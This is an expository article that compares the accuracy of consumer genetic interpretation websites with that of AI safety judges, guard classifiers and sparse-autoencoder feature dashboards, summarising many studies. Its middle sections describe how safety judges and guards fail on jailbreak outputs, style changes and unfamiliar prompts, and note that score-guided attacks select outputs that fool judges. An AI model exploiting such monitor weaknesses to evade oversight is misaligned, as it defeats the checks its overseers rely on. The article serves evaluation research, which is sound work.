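All the researchers worked for Ambry, which sells the kind of confirmation test they recommend. That is a good reason to be careful with the headline result, though probably not to doubt the laboratory work, since sequencing is the standard way to check a chip. Weedon and colleagues, who worked at a university and a public hospital trust, found a much lower confirmation rate for BRCA variants in people whom no doctor had referred. Australian genetics clinics also confirmed few results, estimating in a survey that they had tried to validate results for 34 patients and confirmed three (cited in Van Steijvoort, Goossens and colleagues, 2025, *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing*).

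### Errors in the data and errors of interpretation

A false alarm from a website like Promethease can start in either of two places. The raw file may contain a variant that the customer doesn't have, or the customer may have the variant but the website may wrongly call it dangerous. (An AI dashboard can likewise go wrong in its measurements or in the labels it puts on them.)

Tandy-Connor and colleagues found eight variants that either the testing company or an interpretation service had labeled "increased risk" but their own laboratory had not. The paper's text describes all eight as benign, but its table lists one as of uncertain significance. Another, in BRCA2, appears in nearly a quarter of all copies of the gene in population databases, which makes it too common to be a major cause of a rare cancer syndrome.

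Five of the eight labels came from one patient's report. Doctors were evaluating the patient for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, and the patient told them about one "mutation" in a gene called COL3A1 and four in another called COL5A1. A clinician ordered a 22-gene panel to confirm them, and it came back negative. Ambry then asked for the original report, which had come from a third-party interpretation service. The patient didn't have the COL3A1 variant, and it would have been harmless anyway, so the raw data and the interpretation were both wrong. The panel didn't cover the four COL5A1 variants, which were in stretches of DNA with no proven link to disease. It is unknown whether the patient had these four, but Ambry considered three of them benign and the fourth uncertain, so the label was unjustified either way.

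The laboratory confirmed 26 of the 43 results (60%), but four of those 26 variants were benign and one was uncertain. That leaves 21 results, just under half of the 43, that were both real and harmful.

Liu, Cragun and colleagues (2020), in *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear*, tried to measure the two kinds separately. They compared chip files with sequencing data for five people from the Personal Genome Project, four with 23andMe data and one with Family Tree DNA data. They then examined the underlying sequence by hand for each of the 4,979 disagreements.

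The chips mistook a normal letter for a variant only about once in a thousand times. But each file is so large that this adds up to an estimated 1,300 wrong letters per person, and a few will fall on positions where a variant means disease. The five files contained 64 results that ClinVar, a public archive of variant interpretations, listed as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic. Thirty-one of these were errors in the data.

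The other 33 results were real and involved 21 different variants. Sixteen of those variants have a frequency above 10% in at least one population, so they are unlikely to cause serious disease. A program that applies the professional guidelines for classifying variants rated nine of the 21 benign and another nine uncertain. Liu and colleagues say they can't be sure of this second kind of error without extensive experiments. Still, in these five people, wrong labels seem to have caused about as many false alarms as errors in the raw data.

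The two kinds of error need different fixes. Promethease didn't cause the errors in 23andMe's files, and a perfect database wouldn't have removed them. Sequencing would remove most of them but wouldn't correct outdated labels. The websites' operators are partly responsible for both kinds, because they decide whether to tell users "you have this variant" or "your file lists this variant, and most results like this are wrong".

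### How many people used these websites

Figures for how many customers used third-party tools vary widely. The largest survey, *Third-Party Genetic Interpretation Tools* (2019) by Sarah Nelson, Deborah Bowen and Malia Fullerton, had about 1,100 respondents. Nelson wrote in Medical Xpress (2019) that 89% of them had downloaded their raw data, and that 94% of those who downloaded it had used at least one third-party tool, with an average of three. This means about 84% of all respondents had downloaded their data and used a third-party tool.

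The University of Washington's *People using third party apps to analyze personal genetic data* (2019), a press release about the same survey, instead says that 56% of downloaders used third-party tools. The same sentence then mentions people who researched two kinds of information, so the 56% probably counts those who used tools for more than one purpose. Liu and colleagues also cite the survey as showing that "more than half" of consumers used a tool, which is true but greatly understates the share. Weedon and colleagues cite the 89% and 94% correctly.

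Other figures come from different groups of people. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 321 of 478 people who had taken a consumer test (67%) had used a third-party service. Moscarello, Murray and colleagues (2019) give a figure of "up to 62%" in *Direct-to-consumer raw genetic data and third-party interpretation services*.

None of these is a good estimate for customers in general. Nelson and her colleagues found their respondents through social media. Wang and colleagues did too, advertising on Facebook and Twitter and posting in Reddit forums, including one about Promethease. That probably helps explain why 81% of their users had tried Promethease, compared with 63% of the tool users in the larger survey. People who join a forum about their DNA are more likely than others to have downloaded it, so the surveys are better evidence of what enthusiasts do with the tools than of how many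 people use them.

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 93% of those enthusiasts gave their decision to have their raw data interpreted a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 81% were satisfied or very satisfied with what they got. Many of them also said they didn't understand the information. One wrote that the results were "a lot like astrology for the most part" but extremely enjoyable to explore. More educated users tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were more aware of the limitations.

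High satisfaction is weak evidence that the interpretations were accurate. Only 30% of users had shared their results with a medical provider, and a customer has no particular reason to complain about a false positive that nobody has checked.

### Harms and benefits

For the Ehlers–Danlos patient, the known consequence of the bad report was a genetic panel that found nothing. Others fared worse. Moscarello and colleagues describe four cases from heart clinics in which people believed that they or their child might have a potentially fatal inherited condition. According to Liu and colleagues, some people had surgery or other medical treatment before anyone found out the result was wrong, and others became very anxious.

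Horton and colleagues describe a fictitious patient, Aoife, who gets an ancestry test for Christmas, uses a website that reports a harmful BRCA1 variant in her data, and is scheduled for surgery before a hospital test shows that she doesn't have the variant. The doctors based their examples on real referrals and on cases that others had reported.

Most customers seem to have come to no harm. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (2015), a systematic review, found that the feared anxiety hadn't been confirmed and the hoped-for benefits hadn't appeared. Many people said they intended to live more healthily, but studies didn't find that they did. Robert Green, who directed a large study of consumer test users, and the bioethicist Nita Farahany argued that the research showed no sign of distress or inappropriate treatment, and criticized the FDA for acting on a harm nobody had shown.

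Van Steijvoort and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and concluded that consumer genetic tests had not burdened health care as much as feared. In one of these studies, 105 of 961 customers (11%) had follow-up tests, examinations or procedures within six months because of their results. Eleven Australian genetics services counted only 114 referrals related to consumer tests over about a decade.

Some customers clearly benefited. One study in the review interviewed 11 women who had learned from a consumer test that they had a harmful BRCA variant. When interviewed, one had already had a preventive mastectomy and three were planning one. Their results led to 30 tests of relatives, 13 of which were positive, and one relative was found to have early-stage breast cancer. Third-party websites helped people too. A respondent to Wang and colleagues explored their raw data and found a mutation that causes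 vision loss. A specialist's tests then explained why their eyesight had become so bad. Doctors had misdiagnosed the disease in the family for generations, sometimes as multiple sclerosis.

Most of the reassuring studies followed people who had read the testing company's own reports, which covered fewer variants than websites like Promethease and often had better quality control. Moscarello and colleagues, in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Genetic Interpretation* (2019), say that little data exists on how third-party interpretation affects consumers psychologically or how often it leads to medical follow-up. The studies are also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If one in a thousand of the 26 million customers had an unnecessary operation, that would be 26,000 people.

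The typical user was curious and pleased, and did nothing drastic. The danger was mostly to the few people who acted on an alarming result about a rare variant, which was the kind of result most likely to be wrong.

### Who regulates a website that only reads a file

*Who's on third?* (Guerrini, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) examined whether four US agencies could oversee interpretation services. None had taken an official position on these services. The researchers concluded that federal jurisdiction was limited, but that this could be appropriate for now if the agencies clarified their roles and used the powers they had.

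The gaps come from how each agency's authority is defined. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services oversees laboratories that test human samples for health purposes, but a website that receives a data file never handles a sample. The Office for Civil Rights enforces health privacy law, which covers organizations such as hospitals and insurers but often not consumer genetics companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims by almost any business, but *Polygenic Scores in the Direct-to-Consumer Setting*, a 2023 review, notes that the agency has rarely taken direct action against consumer genetic testing companies.

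The FDA can regulate software as a medical device, but it was unclear whether that included these websites. Gail Javitt, a lawyer who worked on *Who's on third?*, said at a 2019 workshop that companies that interpret raw data without doing any sequencing fell into a regulatory gap. According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Current Landscape of Consumer Genomics* (2020), she thought New York State would probably treat them as laboratories under its own stricter rules, but she didn't know whether the state was enforcing this.

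Some critics wanted less regulation, even of the testing companies. Pacific Standard compared consumer DNA tests to fitness trackers, which people find useful without clinical-grade accuracy, and argued that the FDA should make companies be honest about uncertainty instead of requiring them to remove it. This is reasonable for ancestry or common traits, where the chips are accurate. For a rare BRCA variant, an honest company would have to tell the customer that the result is probably false, and it would need validation data to know that.

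The FDA later tried to expand its oversight of laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. It had long claimed authority over these tests but had mostly not enforced it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement. Laboratory groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, holding that the agency had no authority to regulate laboratories' testing services as devices. The FDA didn't appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations. The rule was about laboratories, so it probably would have had little effect on websites that only interpreted data files.

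Van Steijvoort and colleagues report that some companies now sequence a customer's whole genome and return the raw data without interpretation. Sequencing should produce far fewer false variants than a chip does, but it also gives customers many more real variants to look up, including rare ones with unknown effects.

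## Safety scorers and filters compared with human judgment

Researchers check safety scorers against the judgments of people who have read the same outputs. They do this because no test for harmful text is as conclusive as DNA sequencing, which can show whether a chip identified a rare variant correctly.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides a scorer's job into two steps. The scorer must identify the topic and severity of a request or answer, then apply the written policy to that combination. Under the paper's policy, a statement that women have historically faced discrimination falls in the category of violence and hate, but it is only neutral information, so the correct verdict is safe. A scorer can fail at the first step because it doesn't recognize a slang word, or get that step right and fail at the second by applying some rule other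 than the one in its instructions.

Developers usually validate a scorer by measuring how often it agrees with human labels on a fixed set of outputs. Scorers tend to do well on this test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research institute RAND, notes that LLM judges can approach human-level agreement. But a fixed set contains only certain models' answers to certain requests, and people use scorers on outputs outside it.

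### Judging models under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges score the results of red-teaming. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and sent them to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, and a small and a large version of Gemma. They sent the requests as written and with four kinds of attack, one of which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

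Most attempts fail, and paying people to read all the refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore ran an automatic judge called StrongREJECT over the outputs and had people label only the 6,642 it flagged. The labelers rated each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated willingness to comply and ignored whether the advice would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments, they agreed with the labelers 95% of the time on whether an output was harmful.

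The researchers compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs. Half the outputs for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would get 50% right. Overall accuracy was 51% for one judge and 59% for another. The average is 57% in the paper's text but 53% in one of its captions.

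Accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier judged 45% of Llama's outputs correctly and 58% of the large Gemma model's. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Accuracy also varied by topic and by individual request, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

Moving the judges' thresholds wouldn't have helped much. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. It was lowest for an attack guided by a judge's scores and highest for a version of the same attack without that guidance, as one would expect if the guidance partly selects for outputs that fool judges.

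The judges in the study also tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time, far below its overall accuracy. A majority vote would therefore fix few of these errors.

The researchers propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests using the same labels, so accuracy on new outputs would probably be a bit lower. The smaller benchmark also leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognize.

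### How many of the flags were false

The paper lists its 6,642 labels as 1,437 harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). But 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642 and 5,205 is 78.4%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The percentages are probably the mistake, since the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5.

This matters because people labeled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the share they labeled harmful is StrongREJECT's PPV on those outputs. Nearly four in five of these flags were false if the counts are right, but only about one in five if the percentages are right. Neither fits the paper's description of the split as "relatively balanced".

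False flags inflate the attack success rate, which is normally the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets at least one answer that the judge flags. The paper corrects this using the judge's precision (another name for PPV):

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose one attack gets a flagged answer to 90 of 100 requests, with a precision of 20%, and another gets a flagged answer to 50, with a precision of 60%. The first attack looks much stronger, but multiplying by precision gives corrected rates of 18% and 30%. Similarly, in one of the study's comparisons, the attack that makes thousands of attempts had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

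The correction only removes false alarms. Accounting for missed harm would also require dividing the result by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only half of the successful attacks, the true rate is twice the corrected one. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so it isn't safe to use a figure measured on one attack to correct the results of another.

The formula also assumes that each success rests on a single flagged answer. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged answers to the same request is really harmful. In practice, the chance is probably lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

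### Why the judges scored so close to 50%

The researchers' choice of outputs made a score near 50% likely. StrongREJECT had flagged every output in the comparison, and half of them were harmful, so StrongREJECT itself would have scored exactly 50%. Any judge that always agreed with it would have scored the same, even if both were good at recognizing ordinary refusals. The result therefore mainly shows that other judges were bad at telling StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones.

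Suppose a judge marks 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals and 1,000 are the sort that StrongREJECT flags. If it is right about 99% of the first group and 55% of the second, its overall accuracy is about 95%. The same data would support a vendor who advertises 95% accuracy and a critic who says the judge does little better than chance on the second group.

The study provides almost no information about missed harm, because nobody labeled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. It also wasn't designed to estimate how a judge would do on everyday traffic, where few requests are harmful and few users are attacking the model. Its judges were specialized models from 2024, so a current frontier model might do better.

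The finding is still serious for research on attacks and defenses, because a researcher who reports that a new attack works is relying on the kind of flagged outputs that these judges couldn't sort.

### The same judge with different instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered all 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm, which produced 27,485 usable verdicts. Some instructions asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and others for one overall judgment, and half gave the judge an expert persona.

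The share of answers that the judge labeled harmful varied with its instructions, from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. The average range across the six models was 13.4 percentage points, and most of that came from rewording the instructions rather than from the choice of format or persona. In one pair of claim-by-claim instructions, the judge labeled 15.3% of DeepSeek's answers harmful when it was described as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when it was described as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

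Most of the change came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark and whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't move at all. Someone who cares mainly about weapons or violence can therefore worry less about wording than the headline result suggests. Large differences between models also remained. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 sets, but models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate, and concludes only that current benchmarks are "under-specified".

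Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used up to 500 records of AI agents carrying out tasks and rewrote the safety policy by restructuring sentences, swapping synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite meant the same as the original. The researchers also ran the original policy three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any change to the policy. For contrast, they switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

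| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Their numbers don't really support this. The strict-to-lenient switch changed at least 32% of verdicts, and all but one of the changes were in the right direction. No single kind of equivalent rewrite changed more than about 10% of verdicts. Changing a few percent is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

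The paper rates GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model tested, as "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases with equivalent policies. But rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than running it again with the same wording. The changes therefore seem to come from randomness, which a user could reduce by running the model several times and taking the majority verdict.

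Alloula and colleagues tested bigger changes by giving 13 judges, three of them built for safety, new definitions of what counts as unsafe. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with no definition as with the original one.

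The judges could follow instructions that didn't conflict with their training. Most made no errors under an absurd policy that counted only ball sports as unsafe, although the Claude models and one other misjudged 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the new definitions. They apparently could apply the definitions, but the word "unsafe" made them revert to the rules they had learned in training.

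Weng and colleagues may have found judges so responsive because a lenient policy keeps the usual categories and only raises the threshold for a violation. Their sample may also have contributed, since half of the 300 records they took from ASSEBench, the benchmark they used for the strict-to-lenient switch, were ones that people label differently under strict and lenient standards. By contrast, the definitions that Alloula and colleagues used contradicted the categories themselves. A company can probably tell a judge to be more lenient, but if it writes an unusual policy, it may get verdicts based on a frontier lab's policy without noticing.

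Giving judges facts worked better than giving them rules. For 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual set did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

### Advice is harder to judge than violence

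Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges on GPT-4o-mini's responses to 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 requests about more obvious harms, such as violence and crime. The researchers also translated the requests and responses into five other languages.

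The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. When the judges rated whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the obvious harms and −0.04 for the advice. Across all six languages, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for the obvious harms and stayed just below zero for the advice. (The paper prints identical figures for the advice in French and Farsi, so one row is probably a copying error.) The judges agreed most on whether the model had refused a request about an obvious harm, where alpha was about 0.9.

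Raw agreement on the English advice was as high as 74% mostly because five of the judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. This is a disagreement about policy more than a misreading of the text. It affects any benchmark that combines financial or medical advice and violent crime in a single grade, as AILuminate does.

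*Know Thy Judge* found that changing only an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. *Style Over Substance* (2026) ran eight judges on replies to jailbreaks and found that all eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. Depending on the judge, the safest model was Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But the LLM judges called 93% to 100% of each model's replies unsafe, so their rankings rest on small differences.

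In that study, two annotators also checked the benchmark's human labels by relabeling 145 replies, mostly ones where a change of style had altered a judge's verdict. Their labels matched the existing ones on 133 replies. On the other 12, a judge that disagrees with the benchmark isn't obviously wrong.

### Guards on unfamiliar and ordinary traffic

The usual tests can overstate how well a guard classifier will work on the prompts users send. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. One classifier's AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training for testing. The chance of it ranking a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

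Commercial developers' guards can be much less accurate on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several guards on 1,300 published prompts and 145 that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Its training data may have included the published prompts. The new prompts were also less explicit about their harmful purpose, so they might have been harder for any guard.

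The same guard looks excellent when tested on harmless tasks. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) ran guards on harmless math, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked none of them, while a general LLM judge blocked 17% to 54%, depending on the benchmark. A guard that rarely flags unfamiliar content will raise few false alarms on such tasks but will also miss unfamiliar harm, so both tests are needed.

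*PGuard* (2026) tested its guards on real, harmless text queries. On average, they wrongly blocked between 3.7% and 5.1%, depending on the version, and two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. At a 4% rate, a service that receives a million harmless text queries a day would block 40,000 of them. The PGuard versions blocked at most 0.6% of harmless queries that included other media.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard rejected harmless prompts at a lower rate, 33 of 1,805 (1.8%). Two other guards rejected almost none, which the researchers attribute to more permissive rules rather than better detection.

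A guard's typical mistake can also depend on the subject. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers. Google's ShieldGemma guards raised false alarms much more often than they missed harm, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's safeguard model missed harm more often. But when *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guards on medical questions, ShieldGemma 2B blocked over 98% of the harmful ones and only 1.3% of the harmless ones. A small Llama Guard also blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but 6.4% of the harmless ones, including some that a clinician might reasonably ask. Guards can do well in a defined field with recognizable harms, but a hospital couldn't have used TRACE's results to pick the better of these two.

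Some products use a guard's confidence to decide what to block and what to send to a person. This works only if the guard is well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. *UniGuard* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on material unlike the guards' usual input, such as agents' actions and unfamiliar policies. The gap for the paper's new guard was 35 points smaller than for a small Qwen3Guard model, so the Qwen3Guard model's gap was at least 35 points. Two specialized guards each did well on their own kind of material and worse elsewhere.

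UniGuard's and PGuard's developers ran that test themselves, and both present their guard as an improvement on existing ones. The improvements may be real, but Qwen3Guard-8B also looked best at first, and no longer did when tested on 145 new prompts.

### Should developers release guards openly?

In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller version, for anyone to download. A company can write its own policy in plain language and edit it without retraining the model. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that some experts thought the release could give companies a "false sense of security". An attacker with a copy of a guard model can study it for weaknesses. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, said that open release "can help attackers as well as defenders". OpenAI referred Fortune to its announcement and technical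 report.

Other experts thought the risk was worth taking. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected short-term problems but stronger defenses in the long run, because more people could find and fix the weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that "determined jailbreakers are likely to be successful anyway", so an open guard is still useful against everyone else. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

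John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried about "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety" if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards. A guard that is given each customer's own policy should in principle avoid this, but it might not, since Alloula and colleagues found that judges often applied the standard of safety from their training regardless of the policy they were given.

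A company that installs a closed guard model without testing it can be just as overconfident as one that installs an open one, and outsiders will find it harder to correct the mistake. Researchers could run many of the tests above because Meta, Google and others had let people download their guards.

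## Dashboards of labelled internal features tested against random baselines

Dashboards of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have no reference standard, because nobody can look at a list of activations and say which concepts are in it. Researchers instead test them against a random baseline, a version with some learned part replaced by random values. If the random version scores about as well as the real one, a high score is weak evidence that the tool has found anything.

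### How a dashboard entry is made

The first step is to run a lot of text through a model and record the activations at one layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and Google's Gemma 2 2B, which computes 2,304 numbers per token at the layer studied. The choice of text matters because an SAE can't learn a feature for something that never appears in the text. The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Meta's Llama 3 and reported in *understanding and steering llama 3* that a dataset of chats produced the most effective features for chat applications.

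The SAE's encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of z is one feature, and a feature is active when its entry isn't zero. The decoder stores a direction for each feature, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active ones:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize the average of this loss:

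loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets its weight. Some designs cap the number of active features instead. The loss does not reward features for matching concepts. Researchers hope that features which reconstruct activations well, with only a few active at a time, will be the ones the model uses.

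This step can go wrong in several ways. A good SAE in the study captured about 85% of the variation in the activations, so the other 15% doesn't appear in any dashboard entry. Retraining the same SAE from a different random start gives different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which only about 30% of features were shared between runs. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. For example, a "contract law" feature might stay off for leases because a "lease" feature is on. Checking the features one at a time won't reveal this, and anyone who watches only the "contract law" feature will miss the leases.

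The next step is to collect the passages where a feature is most active, up to 15 in the study, and have a language model write a label for them, such as "sentiment terms". Those passages may not resemble the thousands where the feature is less active. The label can also be wrong or too vague. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which uses an activation verbalizer to write labels, lists "things" and "important words" in its filtering instructions as examples of labels to avoid.

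Finally, Korznikov and colleagues scored the label. They took 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 random ones where it wasn't, and had a second language model guess which were which from the label alone. The score is the share it got right.

Suppose a feature is active only on leases but is labelled "legal text". The guesser will correctly pick out all 50 leases and reject nearly all the random passages, because few of them are about law. The label scores close to 100% even though it is far too broad. The even split also inflates labels' scores, as it does for safety scorers. If a label has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its feature is active in 1% of passages, only about 8% of the passages the guesser picks out will activate the feature.

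At best, the score measures analytic validity, or how well the label predicts when the feature is active. A user will probably read the label as a claim about what the model uses to produce its answer, and the score does not measure whether that claim is valid.

### When researchers know the true features

Korznikov and colleagues lacked a reference standard for real activations, so they created artificial ones from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

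In the easier version, all the features were equally common. A design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, some features appeared in 6% of samples and others in about three samples per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

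This matters less if the goal is to describe typical activity, because the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activations at the frequencies the researchers used. But a safety dashboard is mostly meant to catch rare things, and DNA chips also performed worst on the rarest variants.

How much an SAE recovers also depends on the synthetic data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on a different synthetic dataset, with 16,384 features arranged partly in hierarchies. The average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and their matched true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Nobody knows which synthetic dataset is more like a real language model.

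### Partly random SAEs on real models

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on real activations, along with three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values. The second had trainable decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had encoder weights fixed at random values, so training could change a feature's threshold but not the pattern it responded to.

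The researchers compared them on several tests besides the label score. In probing, they picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how well it predicted the concept alone. Guessing gets 0.50. In causal editing, they changed the features for a word like "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma:

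| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, random baselines match trained SAEs on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure comes from whichever random version did best on that test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on every test.

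The version that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with any other direction training pushes it toward, while two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So that decoder could learn quite a lot, and its encoder could learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.3. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

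A label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the version with the random encoder is the fairest baseline for labels. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features having a label score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The label score therefore drops when the encoder is random, but it barely changes when the decoder directions are mostly random.

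Trained SAEs also beat the random versions more often than the summary suggests. Across two models and three layers, they did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on probing. Chanin ran the same tests repeatedly on one unchanged SAE and found that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it exceeds about 0.016 for label scores or 0.035 for single-feature probing. By that standard, the 0.03 gap in label scores is real but small, and the 0.03 gap in probing could be noise.

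TopK's success with artificial data didn't carry over. On Gemma's activations, its random versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

The features on a dashboard may still be meaningful despite these results. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". If the tests are easy enough, a trained SAE might find real concepts and still score only slightly better than a random one. A vendor who advertises a label score of 0.90 should therefore also publish the score of a random version, because buyers will interpret 0.90 differently if they know the random version scored 0.87.

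### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model instead of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They replaced the learned weights with random numbers in models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. For the larger models, labels for the features these SAEs found scored about as well as labels for features from the trained models. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, and label scores fell to near chance.

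This happens because even a random network passes along information about the current input word. A feature in such a network can be active whenever the word "serendipitous" appears, and the label "the word serendipitous" will then predict its activity perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing.

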